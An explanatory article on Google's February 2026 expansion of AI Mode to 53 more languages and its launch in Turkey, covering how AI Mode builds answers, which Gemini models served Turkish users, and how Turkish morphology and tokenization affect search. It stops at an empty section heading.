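# Google's February 2026 expansion of AI Mode to 53 more languages and its launch in Turkey

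## What Google launched in February 2026

AI Mode is the conversational page of Google Search, where users receive answers in generated text with links to websites and can ask follow-up questions. On 18 February 2026, Google added 53 languages to AI Mode. The same day, it began releasing AI Mode in Turkey, along with AI Overviews, the short generated summaries that appear above the ordinary results for some searches. Turkish was not one of the 53 languages. Google had supported it in AI Mode since October 2025, but not in Turkey.

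### Search, Gemini and the two AI features

Google Search began in the late 1990s as a way to find web pages. Programs called crawlers fetch pages, and Google stores their contents in an index. When someone enters a query, ranking software lists links to the pages that seem most useful. For most of the product's history, users had to open those pages and read them, except when Google showed a box with the weather or a short passage quoted from a site.

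A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It can then write, translate, summarise and answer questions. Gemini is Google's family of such models. Google's *Gemini*, an introduction for Turkish readers, presents Pro as the model for a wide range of tasks, Flash as the fast and cheap one, and Nano as the one small enough to run on a phone. Google's chatbot app is also called Gemini, and it was available in Turkey before AI Mode. The app is a separate product from Search, with separate user numbers.

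AI Overviews and AI Mode both show text written by Gemini on a search page. An AI Overview is a summary that Google's software may place above the results of an ordinary search. AI Mode is a conversational page that users open themselves, through a tab beside the search results, in the Google app or at its own web address. On its help page, Google calls AI Mode its "most powerful AI search experience". It accepts typed text, speech, images and PDF files, and it saves conversations so that users can return to them. The system splits a question into subtopics and searches for them all at the same time. If its confidence in a generated answer is too low, it may show links instead.

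The Turkish search-marketing agency ZEO illustrated the difference between AI Overviews and AI Mode with two queries. "When is Valentine's Day?" suits an AI Overview because one line answers it. Comparing visa-free countries for a honeymoon by season and budget suits AI Mode because the user will probably want to narrow the answer down with several follow-up questions.

Google had started to join AI Overviews and AI Mode before the Turkish launch. 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026) reported on 27 January that tapping "Show more" to finish reading an Overview now opened AI Mode's chat interface. The same update made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews worldwide. Turkey therefore received the two features already joined. In Turkish, Google calls AI Overviews *AI Bakışı* and AI Mode *AI Modu*, though Turkish journalists often call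 AI Mode *Yapay Zeka Modu*, using the Turkish words for artificial intelligence.

### Two announcements on one day

Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, announced the new languages on X. He said the 53 additions were "spoken by more than a billion people", according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026), which reproduced his statement and the full list. He did not explain how Google had arrived at that figure. It is plausible, since the additions include Punjabi, Swahili, Hausa and Filipino, but many speakers of the new languages could already use AI Mode in another language. Nearly every adult Welsh speaker also speaks English, and most Catalan speakers also speak Spanish. The number of people who could use AI Mode for the first time because of the expansion must therefore be well below a billion.

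Google announced the Turkish launch in a separate post on its blog. According to ZEO's *Google AI Mode and AI Overview Finally Live in Türkiye*, Google wrote in that post that it would roll out both features gradually. The agency wrote that it had long wondered when they would arrive.

Google keeps separate lists of the languages and the countries and territories that AI Mode supports, and a user's language and location must both be listed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Expands To 35 New Languages & 40 Countries* (2025) reproduces the language list as of 9 October 2025, which includes Turkish. The accompanying list of countries in Europe, the Middle East and Africa does not include Türkiye. Going by the two lists, a Turkish speaker could use AI Mode in Turkish in Berlin from that autumn, but not in Istanbul.

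France is a similar case. French has been a supported language since October 2025, but France was missing from the country list then and was still missing in June 2026, when the list on Google's help page did include Turkey. So a country can be missing even if Google's models can handle its language. It is unclear why Turkey's launch was delayed. Fox's post does not mention Turkey, and ZEO's account of the Turkish announcement gives no reason.

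### From one country to two hundred

AI Mode was under a year old when it reached Turkey. Google first offered it in March 2025 as an English-language experiment in the United States, through Search Labs, a programme in which users sign up to try unfinished features. Google (2025), announcing the Indian version, dated the first release outside Labs to its I/O developer conference that May. The Keyword's *Google rolls out AI Mode to UK users*, from a marketing newsletter, dates the end of the US sign-up requirement to mid-June. Both dates can be right if the release took some weeks. India followed in June, also in English and through Labs, with a wider release some weeks later, and the United Kingdom came next.

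In August 2025, Google expanded AI Mode from those three countries to more than 180, still in English, as Economy Middle East's *Google expands AI-powered search mode to more than 180 countries* reported. Google (2025) told users in the Middle East and North Africa on 21 August that it was "starting first in English" and would add languages later. So most of the world got AI Mode in English before it was available in local languages, whereas Turkish had been ready for months when Google launched AI Mode in Turkey.

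In September, Google began expanding AI Mode beyond English by adding Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. It wrote in *AI Mode is now available in five new languages around the world* that building a global search engine "goes far beyond translation". Spanish came next, bringing the total to seven languages, including English. HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted the Spanish notice on 24 September as *Try AI Mode in Spanish today* (2025).

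On 7 October Google expanded both lists. Hema Budaraju, a vice president for Search, announced "more than 35 new languages and over 40 new countries and territories", for a total of over 200. The new places included many in Europe. Budaraju (2025) wrote in *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* that the release would take about a week. Turkey had missed both big country expansions. It joined about six months after the first and four months after the second. Turkish users waited even longer for AI Overviews, which Google had introduced in the United States in May 2024.

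### The languages

The list that Search Engine Roundtable printed in February has 98 entries. Chinese and Serbian each appear twice, Chinese in simplified and traditional characters and Serbian in the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, so the list covers 96 languages. It includes all 43 entries from the October list, so 55 are new, two more than Fox announced.

| Where the language is chiefly spoken | Entries on the February 2026 list but not on the October 2025 list |
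|---|---|
| Europe (18) | Albanian, Basque, Belarusian, Bosnian, Catalan, Estonian, Faroese, Galician, Icelandic, Irish, Latvian, Macedonian, Maltese, Romansh, Serbian (Latin), Slovenian, Welsh, Western Frisian |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (13) | Afrikaans, Akan, Amharic, Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Oromo, Somali, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Tswana, Wolof, Yoruba, Zulu |
| Caucasus, Central Asia and Mongolia (9) | Armenian, Azerbaijani, Georgian, Kazakh, Kyrgyz, Mongolian, Tajik, Turkmen, Uzbek |
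| Middle East and South Asia (8) | Gujarati, Kurdish, Nepali, Odia, Pashto, Punjabi, Sindhi, Sinhala |
| South-East Asia and the Pacific (6) | Burmese, Cebuano, Filipino, Khmer, Lao, Maori |
| South America (1) | Quechua |

The gap of two probably goes back to October. Google's statements about that month differ. Rajan Patel, a Google executive, wrote of 36 new languages, while Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Arabic* has 38. Patel's number fits the list of 9 October, because seven earlier languages and 36 new ones make 43. The number in the Arabic post fits the later total, because 7, 38 and 53 make 98. All the figures would be consistent if Google added two more languages to the October batch after Search Engine Roundtable copied the list. Two of the entries in the table would then be a few months older than the rest. This is an inference from the sums, and Google has not named the two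 languages.

The October list consisted mostly of national languages with many internet users, plus eight of the large languages of South Asia. It contained no language native to sub-Saharan Africa, and the clearest change is the addition of 13 languages spoken chiefly there. The new list also adds the last five official languages of the European Union that AI Mode lacked (Estonian, Irish, Latvian, Maltese and Slovenian), although its only Portuguese is Brazilian. The other new languages have little in common. They include Romansh, which has some tens of thousands of speakers in Switzerland, and Punjabi, which has well over a hundred million. A language's presence on the list is no evidence that AI Mode's answers in it are as good as those in English.

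Turkish had been the only Turkic language in AI Mode until this expansion, which added Azerbaijani, Kazakh, Kyrgyz, Turkmen and Uzbek. Google also added Kurdish, the most widely spoken minority language in Turkey, as AI Mode launched there. The table lists it only as "Kurdish", so it is unclear which variety Google supports. Most Kurds in Turkey speak Kurmanji and write it in the Latin alphabet, while Sorani, the other main variety, is spoken in Iraq and Iran and uses a form of the Arabic script.

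Google's help page still had the same 98 entries in June 2026. In May, the company used the phrase "98 languages" for a related feature, so it evidently counts the two scripts of Chinese and of Serbian separately.

### What Turkish users have had since

The gradual release seems to have taken two to three weeks. *Google's "AI Overview" is convenience for readers but a big risk* (2026), from Üsküdar University in Istanbul, gives 7 March as the date of full availability in Turkey, 17 days after the announcement. The article reports a journalism professor's warning to news sites and treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as one feature, so the date could refer to either.

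The next large change came at the I/O conference in May 2026, and this time Turkey was in the first group of countries. In a press text for Turkish journalists, Google (2026) announced that a redesigned search box would work in Turkey from that day, as in every other country and language with AI Mode. The company called it the biggest upgrade to the box in more than 25 years. The box grows to fit a long question and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs as well as words. It also suggests ways to phrase the question, which goes further than the old autocomplete. From the same day, users everywhere could type a follow-up question directly under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode with the context kept, and AI Mode moved to a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

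Several other announcements in the same text are less definite for Turkey:

- Generative interfaces, meaning charts, simulations and small interactive tools that the system builds to suit a question, were available in Turkey "from today" according to the introduction. Further down, Liz Reid, the head of Search, promised them to all users "this summer".
- Personal Intelligence, which lets AI Mode draw on a user's Gmail and Google Photos if the user connects them, went to nearly 200 countries and territories in 98 languages, without a subscription. Turkish is one of the 98, but the text has no list of the countries.
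- Information agents, which keep watch on a topic in the background and send updates, were to go first to paying subscribers in the summer.
- Having Google telephone a business on the user's behalf, and building a lasting dashboard inside Search, were for the United States first.

In June, users in Türkiye also could not choose Gemini 3 Pro, a slower and stronger model for hard questions. The AI Mode menu offered it only in English and only in certain other countries.

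Google kept changing both features through the summer and autumn. On 29 August, Küstür (2026) reported in *Google AI Bakışı ile arama sonuçlarını daha aşağı taşıyor* that Google had begun to expand AI Overviews automatically for some searches, which pushes the ordinary results further down the page. DonanımHaber's *Google, AI sohbetlerini doğrudan arama sayfasına taşıyor* described a new sidebar on the desktop search page that holds a user's past AI Mode conversations. Both reports are in Turkish, but Google often releases features country by country, so neither proves that people in Turkey have the change. Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries at the end of October and set no date for Turkey, according to Küstür (2026) in *Google, Yapay Zeka Modu reklamlarını büyütüyor*. The interim order in the Turkish competition case over these features followed on 2 November.

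AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users worldwide in May 2026, and AI Mode had more than 1 billion, a year after its general release in the United States. Both figures come from *I/O 2026*, the edited text of the chief executive's conference speech (Pichai, 2026). Reid added that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. These are Google's own counts, and the company did not define an active user. AI Overviews appear whether or not anyone asks for them, so their figure largely measures how often Google shows them. The AI Mode figure looks more like a count of people who chose the product, but since January anyone who taps "Show more" under an Overview also ends up in AI Mode, and Google has not explained whether it counts them. Pichai gave no separate figure for Turkey.

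## How AI Mode turns a question into an answer

Google explains how AI Mode works in its help pages and in documentation for website owners, so the order of the steps is well established. Much of the detail about each step is inferred, because Google has not published the instructions it gives the model, the searches the model generates or the rules for choosing links.

Google (2026) gives the fullest account in a guide for website owners, introduced in May. It describes two techniques that AI Mode and AI Overviews share. The first, which Google calls query fan-out, is to run simultaneous searches on subtopics. The second is grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation, which bases the answer on pages that the search engine retrieves rather than only on what the model learned in training.

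When AI Mode launched in Turkey, the agency ZEO asked it for affordable, visa-free honeymoons abroad and got direct suggestions. A user in Istanbul might type *balayı için vizesiz ve uygun fiyatlı yurt dışı tatil önerileri*. ZEO did not publish the searches behind the answer, so a step-by-step account of how AI Mode handles this question can only be an illustration.

### Reading the question

Google says little about this step. When it brought Gemini 3 into Search on 18 November 2025, Google wrote that the model "better understands the intent and nuance of your request". Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, says the current default, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, is supposed to cope better with typos, very specific requirements and multi-part questions.

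The honeymoon question doesn't mention the traveller's passport, which affects the answer most. The language and location both suggest a Turkish citizen, and the system presumably assumes one. But a Turkish speaker in Berlin with a German passport could type the same words and need a different list. Even among Turkish citizens, senior civil servants and some other groups can hold a green passport, which lets them enter most of the European Union without a visa, while holders of the ordinary maroon passport need one. "Affordable" is equally unclear because the user gives no budget.

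A wrong guess here will make the answer useless to that user, even if every later step works perfectly. Personal Intelligence might use a user's past searches and connected apps to fill some of the gaps, but Google offered that feature only in the United States when AI Mode reached Turkey. A Turkish user had to include the passport and budget in the question or correct the answer afterwards.

### From one question to many searches

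Google states that the model itself generates the fan-out searches. Its example is the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which might lead to searches for the best herbicides, for ways to remove weeds without chemicals and for ways to prevent them. The honeymoon question could produce something like this:

| Possible sub-search (illustration) | Meaning | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
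| *Türk vatandaşlarından vize istemeyen ülkeler* | countries that do not require a visa from Turkish citizens | entry rules, ideally on an official site |
| *vizesiz balayı rotaları* | visa-free honeymoon routes | travel articles and travel agencies' lists |
| *yurt dışı balayı kişi başı maliyet* | honeymoon abroad, cost per person | package prices and travellers' reports |
| *İstanbul çıkışlı ucuz uçak biletleri* | cheap flights from Istanbul | airlines and booking sites |
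| *balayı için hangi ay nereye gidilir* | where to go for a honeymoon in which month | climate and season guides |

The real number may be much larger. Nick Fox has put it at tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches for a single request, according to PPC Land's *AI Mode*, an overview from a marketing news site. Google has given no average, so the number for a typical question is unclear. Some questions may involve no fan-out, because Google's *AI features and your website* (2025) says only that the two features "may" use it. Google also wrote that Gemini 3 could run more searches than earlier models, so the number depends partly on the model. PPC Land also describes a version of the technique that breaks one image into dozens of searches.

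Running the searches at the same time saves the user from waiting, but it works better for the lawn question than for the honeymoon question. To look up hotel prices in visa-free countries, the system first needs a list of those countries, which is the subject of another search. Either the model supplies likely countries from memory when it writes the searches, or it runs a second round after the first results come in. Google's guide mentions only concurrent searches. If the model relies on memory, the hotel searches could leave out a country that recently dropped its visa requirement.

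A poor set of searches limits the answer. If none of them covers the season, AI Mode may recommend a beach in its rainy months. If one looks for countries where a visa is easy to get, the results will include places that require a visa. Google advises users on its help page to ask several versions of a question to get the best answer. That advice makes sense if different wording leads to different searches, although Google does not give this as the reason.

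### Retrieving pages and data

Google says the core ranking systems that order its ordinary search results also retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from its search index for the answer. A page is eligible only if Google has indexed it, can show it with a snippet (the short extract under a link), and the owner has not opted the site out of the AI features. Owners do not need to add special files or markup. Google also says its systems can pick out the relevant part of a page that covers several topics, so the model probably receives passages rather than whole pages, though this is an inference.

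Some of the material does not come from web pages. Google's guide says that answers can include product listings and local business information, which companies supply through Merchant Center and Google Business Profiles. PPC Land puts Google's product database at more than 60 billion listings. For the honeymoon, hotel profiles might provide locations and ratings. Current air fares would be more useful, and Google runs its own flight search, but the guide does not say whether AI Mode uses it for such questions.

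Outsiders dispute how thorough the retrieval is. PPC Land reports that DEJAN, a search-marketing agency, ran controlled experiments in May 2025 and concluded that AI Mode uses FastSearch, an internal Google system revealed in American antitrust filings. FastSearch returns results faster than the full ranking process, but at lower quality. Google has not confirmed that AI Mode uses it. The idea is plausible, because AI Mode runs hundreds of searches for one question, which gives Google a strong reason to limit the computing power each one uses. But the experiments predate Gemini 3 and the Turkish launch, and DEJAN inferred the system from AI Mode's output. If DEJAN is right, a page that ranks well in ordinary search could still be missing from the material behind an AI answer.

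Even the full ranking process estimates a page's relevance and quality without checking whether its claims are true. For visa rules, the best source would be the Turkish Foreign Ministry or the destination's embassy, but a travel agency's list of "20 visa-free honeymoon paradises" matches the question more closely. Such a list may be two years old or mix visa-free countries with those that issue a visa at the border. Some sites also try to influence the answers. Google warns site owners not to create separate pages for every possible fan-out query to manipulate its AI responses, and in May 2026 it extended its spam policies to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

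### Writing the answer and attaching the links

A Gemini model writes the answer. Google says its systems review specific information from the retrieved pages and use it to generate the response. Grounded systems generally put the retrieved text into the model's input along with the question, and the model then produces its answer token by token. Google's version presumably works the same way. Grounding makes the answer more likely to match the pages, but the model can still misstate them or draw on what it learned in training.

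Google says on its help page that AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss context. For example, an article for civil servants might list Italy and Greece as visa-free, but state only in its first paragraph that the list is for green passports. If the model receives the list without that paragraph, it could mislead nearly every couple who asks, even if it reports the article accurately.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If AI Mode recommends three countries and gives the entry rule, approximate cost and best season for each, the answer contains nine facts. If each had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all nine would be right only 63% of the time. The 95% is an assumed figure, and in practice errors tend to cluster, but the example shows why an answer can be mostly right and still contain a mistake that matters.

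Google describes the links in an answer as leading to pages that support its information, but does not say how the system matches a link to a sentence. In its 2025 documentation, Google wrote that its models identify more supporting pages while they generate a response, which allows them to show a wider range of links than a classic search does. If so, the model may have linked some pages because they cover the same subject, not because it used them to write the sentence beside the link.

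This is how a sentence can end up with a link that does not support it. An answer might state that a country is visa-free and that a week there costs a certain amount, then link to a page that confirms the entry rule but does not mention the cost. A user who opens the page and sees the right country may assume it confirms the price too. Google advises people to check important information in more than one place, which for a visa rule means checking the embassy's page.

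### Layouts and tools built for one question

AI Mode can also generate part of the page around the text, which Google calls generative UI (user interface). According to Google's November 2025 announcement, Gemini 3 analyses the question, chooses a layout with elements such as images, tables and grids, and can write the code for an interactive tool while the user waits. Google's examples were a simulation of three bodies attracting one another by gravity and a calculator that compares two mortgages. On a Google podcast, Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Search, said he had asked for a visualisation of lift to teach his daughter and got a small window with arrows running over a wing (PPC Land, 2026).

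For the honeymoon, the system might build a table of countries by month, or a calculator that adds up flights and hotel nights. The calculator's total appears on no website, so a link can support the inputs at most. If the code leaves out the second traveller's ticket, checking the sources won't reveal the mistake.

Turkish users did not have these tools at launch because they required the Gemini 3 Pro option, which was still unavailable in Turkey. Google had extended that option to paying subscribers in nearly 120 countries and territories in December 2025, according to its *Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro in Search*.

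### Showing only links

Google says on its help page that AI Mode falls back to plain links when confidence is low, but it does not explain how the system measures confidence, how low it has to be or how often this happens. A shortage of relevant pages or contradictions between them might lower confidence, but this is a guess.

The fallback should work best for obscure questions, where the system finds little, and offer less protection against widely repeated errors. If five travel sites have copied the same outdated list of visa-free countries, the retrieved pages will agree, and a measure based on agreement would count that as evidence of reliability. Users would then get a fluent but outdated answer with five links.

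### Sending hard questions to a stronger model

Stronger models generally take longer and cost more to run, so Google does not use the strongest one for everything. In November 2025 it announced that Search would automatically send the most challenging questions in AI Mode and AI Overviews to Gemini 3 Pro and leave simpler ones to faster models. It planned to offer this first to paying subscribers in the United States. Engineers call software that chooses between models in this way a router.

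The router went live on 26 November, apparently only in AI Mode at first. Fox's post on X originally mentioned AI Overviews too, but he removed the mention about half an hour later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025). AI Overviews must have followed within weeks, because Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* reports that Gemini 3 first reached them through a router.

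Google does not say how the router identifies a hard question. Length would be a poor guide, because the honeymoon question has ten words in Turkish but a good answer has to combine a legal rule, prices and the weather. The model also generates the fan-out searches, so routing a question to the wrong model could make both the searches and the written answer worse.

There is no sign that Google had extended automatic routing to Turkey by February 2026. Turkish users could not select Gemini 3 Pro manually either, so the faster model probably answered all their questions in AI Mode, even the hard ones.

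### How AI Overviews differ

AI Overviews also use grounding and may use fan-out. According to Google's documentation, they appear only when its systems determine that a summary is "additive to classic Search", and they often do not appear. Google has not published a list of the kinds of queries that qualify.

Google's *Just ask anything*, which announced the January 2026 changes, calls an AI Overview "a quick snapshot", though Google gives no maximum length. The page often shows only the first part, with a button to expand it. PPC Land cites a study of 70 users, published in May 2025, in which 88% expanded the shortened text but the median user scrolled through only 30% of it. Although the study was small and the button worked differently then, the results suggest that many readers will miss a qualification near the end of a summary, such as a warning that a list applies only to green passports.

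Google says the two features may use different models and techniques, so their answers and links will vary. Someone who searches for visa-free honeymoons and then opens AI Mode could see different countries there than in the summary.

Google began testing a direct link from AI Overviews to AI Mode on phones on 1 December 2025, with an "Ask anything" button at the bottom of an expanded Overview. It released the link worldwide in January, and the May version worked on computers as well as phones, according to Google.

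Google says the context of the Overview carries over to AI Mode. Suppose the summary names three countries and the user asks *hangisi ekimde daha ucuz?* ("which is cheaper in October?"). The question makes sense only if AI Mode also receives the original query and probably the text of the summary, since "which" refers to the countries in it. If so, a mistake in the summary can carry over too. For example, if the summary wrongly includes a country that requires a visa, AI Mode might still compare its October prices because the follow-up doesn't mention visas. Users can avoid this by repeating important conditions in the follow-up.

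### The Gemini versions behind the answers

AI Mode started in March 2025 on a custom version of Gemini 2.0 and moved to Gemini 2.5 that May, according to PPC Land. In November, Google added Gemini 3 Pro as an option for American subscribers. In December, it made Gemini 3 Flash the default in AI Mode everywhere. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out Gemini 3 Flash to AI Mode in Search globally* reported that the model brought Gemini 3's reasoning with less delay. Google brought Gemini 3 to AI Overviews on 27 January 2026.

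The Turkish launch announcement used the name "Gemini 3", which covers more than one model. In AI Mode, it almost certainly meant Gemini 3 Flash, the worldwide default. For AI Overviews, Google's announcement named only the Gemini 3 family, though PPC Land reported that Flash served most users in Search.

In May, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the new default model for AI Mode in every country, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Now Powered By Gemini 3.5 Flash With New Agentic Features* (2026) also reported. Google said the model produced tokens four times as fast as other leading models. Speed matters a great deal because AI Mode has to search, read and write while the user waits, which helps to explain why the default has so often been a Flash model.

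By August it was no longer clear which model most people were getting. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, had reported that the default was Gemini 3.5 Flash, while search consultants who tested the menu said the default was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a lighter version judging by its name. PPC Land described the disagreement and noted that Google doesn't name a default in its documentation. Google can therefore change the model that writes the answers and announce the change only on social media, or possibly not at all.

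Google then introduced four Gemini 4 models in AI Mode in under two months. Paying subscribers worldwide could select Gemini 4 Argon from 13 October (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon*) and Gemini 4 Carbon by 10 November (Schwartz, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode*).

The change reached everyone else on 12 November, when *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced the model for Search worldwide. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that Hydrogen became the default in AI Mode for all users and took over the hardest questions in AI Overviews. AI Overviews therefore once again send difficult questions to a different model. Google said that Hydrogen's reasoning improved the fan-out and led to a broader range of links. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search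 with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) reported that the improvements, including more images, comparison tables and interactive tools, would reach all the languages that AI Mode supports, which include Turkish.

The latest addition is Gemini 4 Neon, which Google began offering to subscribers on 3 December. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*, reported that it appears in the menu beside Hydrogen. For people in Turkey who do not pay, the sequence looks like this:

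| Period | AI Mode (*AI Modu*) | AI Overviews (*AI Bakışı*) |
|---|---|---|
| From 18 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, inferred from the worldwide default | Gemini 3 |
| From 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, or possibly Flash-Lite by August | Gemini 3, unless Google changed it without an announcement |
| From 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest questions; the model for the others is unclear |

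Hydrogen arrived two days into a core update, as Southern noted. A core update broadly changes the ranking systems, which also select the pages for AI answers. Google was therefore changing both how AI Mode found pages and how it wrote answers in the same week. If AI Mode gave a Turkish couple different honeymoon advice in mid-November than in October, the cause could have been the new model, the new ranking or a page updated in between.

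## What it takes to serve another language

To answer in a new language, AI Mode needs a model that reads and writes it, enough web pages in that language, a ranking system that works on them, safety filters that recognise harmful text, and knowledge of the places where people speak it. Any of these can be missing while the others work. For example, AI Mode might write fluent Wolof but find hardly any pages in it. It might also find thousands of Turkish pages but pick one that applies only to Turks living in Germany.

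### Google's evidence of quality

Google wrote that building a global search engine "goes far beyond translation" in its September 2025 post about the first five AI Mode languages after English, when AI Mode still ran on Gemini 2.5. It added that search requires "a nuanced understanding of local information" and said AI Mode was now locally relevant in each new language, but the post included no test results to support this.

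Google does not appear to have published quality figures for individual languages in February 2026 either. Fox's announcement gave only the numbers of languages and speakers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a summary of the model's tests and limitations, lists AI Mode among the products that offer the model but does not break down test results by language.

In May, Liz Reid told the broadcaster NDTV that earlier Search features sometimes took "months or even years" to reach every country and language, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says AI Mode Can Now Scale Faster Across Languages*. She said AI Mode reached many of them within a few months because the models are more multilingual by design. This is plausible, since one model learns all the languages together and engineers don't have to build a separate system for each. But her explanation doesn't address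 the quality of the answers, and she gave no comparison data.

Google chose the 13 African languages according to current search activity, IT-Online reported, so people evidently wanted them. It also did some work specific to these languages, drawing on Waxal, a Google project that combines machine learning with linguistic research and community collaboration, according to Citizen Digital's *Swahili, Somali among 13 African languages added to Google AI Search*. The accuracy of answers in Hausa, for example, remains unknown. Google invited African users to send feedback to help refine the feature, so some testing presumably happened after the release.

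### How Turkish builds words

Turkish is agglutinative, which means it builds words by adding endings one after another, each with its own meaning. *Evlerimizden* ("from our houses") consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* (our) and *-den* (from). The vowels in the endings change to match the word's vowels, so the same three endings are spelled differently in *okullarımızdan* ("from our schools").

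A Turkish noun can be singular or plural, can take one of six possessive endings or none, and has six cases. That makes 2 × 7 × 6 = 84 combinations, although some are spelled the same. The English noun "house" has four written forms, counting "house's" and "houses'". Turkish verbs have even more forms. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which presents a set of Turkish language tests, gives the example *gideceksin*, a single word meaning "you will go". Its Turkish texts typically have fewer words than the English ones but many more distinct word forms.

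This matters for search because a page may contain *evlerimizden* when the user typed *ev*. One remedy is stemming, in which software strips the endings from both the query and the page and compares what is left. But some endings are essential to what the user is asking. In the honeymoon search, *vizesiz* ("without a visa") is *vize* plus *-siz*, and a program that strips *-siz* will look for pages about visas in general. Negation can also appear inside a word, so *vize isteyen ülkeler* are countries that require a visa, while *vize istemeyen ülkeler* are countries that don't.

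The other common remedy is to compare meanings. A model converts the query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This handles unfamiliar word forms better than stemming does, but it can blur small differences like the one between *isteyen* and *istemeyen*. Large search engines generally combine several methods.

### The dotted and dotless i

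Turkish has two versions of the letter i. The dotless *ı* is capitalized as *I*, and the dotted *i* as *İ*. Software that lowercases text by English rules turns every *I* into a dotted *i*, which can produce a different word. *Sınır* means "border" and *sinir* means "nerve" or "anger", so a search index built this way would file a headline about a *SINIR* crossing under *sinir*.

People leave out Turkish letters when they use a foreign keyboard or are in a hurry. Someone who types *sinir* could mean *sinir* ("nerve") or *sınır* ("border"), so the search engine has to accept both spellings and use the rest of the query to choose. If the next word is *kapisi* ("gate"), the user almost certainly means a border crossing.

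Google has offered ordinary search in Turkish for many years, so it must have dealt with these problems already. AI Mode uses the same ranking systems and presumably benefits from that work. Some of it should also help with the languages added in February. Azerbaijani has the same two letters, and Kazakh, Kyrgyz, Turkmen and Uzbek build words in much the same way as Turkish. So does Quechua, an unrelated language in which *wasinchikkunamanta* also means "from our houses". But ranking systems have far less Quechua text to learn the endings from, and spellings differ between regions.

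### Token counts in English, Turkish and Bashkir

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Most tokenizers start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until they reach a fixed number of tokens. Words common in the sample end up as one token, and rare words remain in pieces. A sample that is mostly English therefore produces a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens for English.

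*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared six models on English, Turkish and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia that has little digital text and is not on Google's list.

| Language | Tokens per word, lowest to highest of the six models |
|---|---|
| English | 1.26–1.37 |
| Turkish | 3.00–3.75 |
| Bashkir | 2.92–7.80 |

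The paper attributes the wide range for Bashkir to its lack of text. Turkish is also agglutinative, but its figures vary little between models. All six vocabularies include the Cyrillic letters that Bashkir uses. The lowest Bashkir figure is slightly below the lowest Turkish one, which suggests that Bashkir isn't inherently harder to encode.

These counts are per word, so they exaggerate the Turkish disadvantage, because Turkish can say the same thing in fewer words. The three English words "from our houses" take about four tokens at the English rate, and the single Turkish word *evlerimizden* takes three to four at the Turkish rate. Whole texts save proportionally fewer words than this phrase does. Assuming a Turkish translation has a quarter fewer words than the English original, it would need roughly 1.7 to 2.2 times as many tokens.

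Two studies of the same OpenAI tokenizer show how much the results depend on the method. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) divided the number of tokens by the number of words in translated sentences from a standard test set.

| Language | Whole text, English = 1 (Câmara) | Per word, English = 1 (Somide) |
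|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.47 | 1.88 |
| Zulu | 1.62 | 2.26 |
| Wolof | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Hausa | 2.15 | 1.35 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 1.85 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 7.36 |

Zulu, like Turkish, packs a lot into each word, so counting tokens per word makes it look worse. Hausa and Yoruba look much better. The texts were different, so word length may not explain the whole difference. Somide treats the per-word ratio as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning, which is right only if both languages need the same number of words. Câmara's method is the better guide to cost, although it uses a legal declaration rather than everyday language. Quechua, which Somide did not measure, needed 1.59 times as many tokens as English in Câmara's count.

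Gemini's tokenizer cannot be inspected. The closest substitute is the one in Gemma 3, Google's family of downloadable models. Gemini 2.0 uses the same tokenizer, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026). On translated news, Serval found that the Gemma 3 tokenizer needed 1.41 times as many tokens for French as for English, 1.64 times for Wolof, 1.67 for Basque and 2.43 for Khmer. Google seems to have done well with difficult scripts, since Khmer needed 3.24 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's tokenizer and over 14 times as many on that of the French company Mistral. Somide found a similar gap for Amharic, with a per-word ratio of 2.47 on the newer Gemma 4 and 7.36 on OpenAI's tokenizer.

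AI Mode users do not pay per token, but they wait longer when an answer takes more tokens to write. An answer that took five seconds to write in English would take about eight in Wolof at Serval's ratio. The context limit is less likely to be a problem, since Gemini 3 Pro can take in up to a million tokens. A low token count does not mean that the model performs well in the language. Wolof and Basque have nearly the same ratio, although Basque has much more text online.

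### Why Google can't simply add tokens for every language

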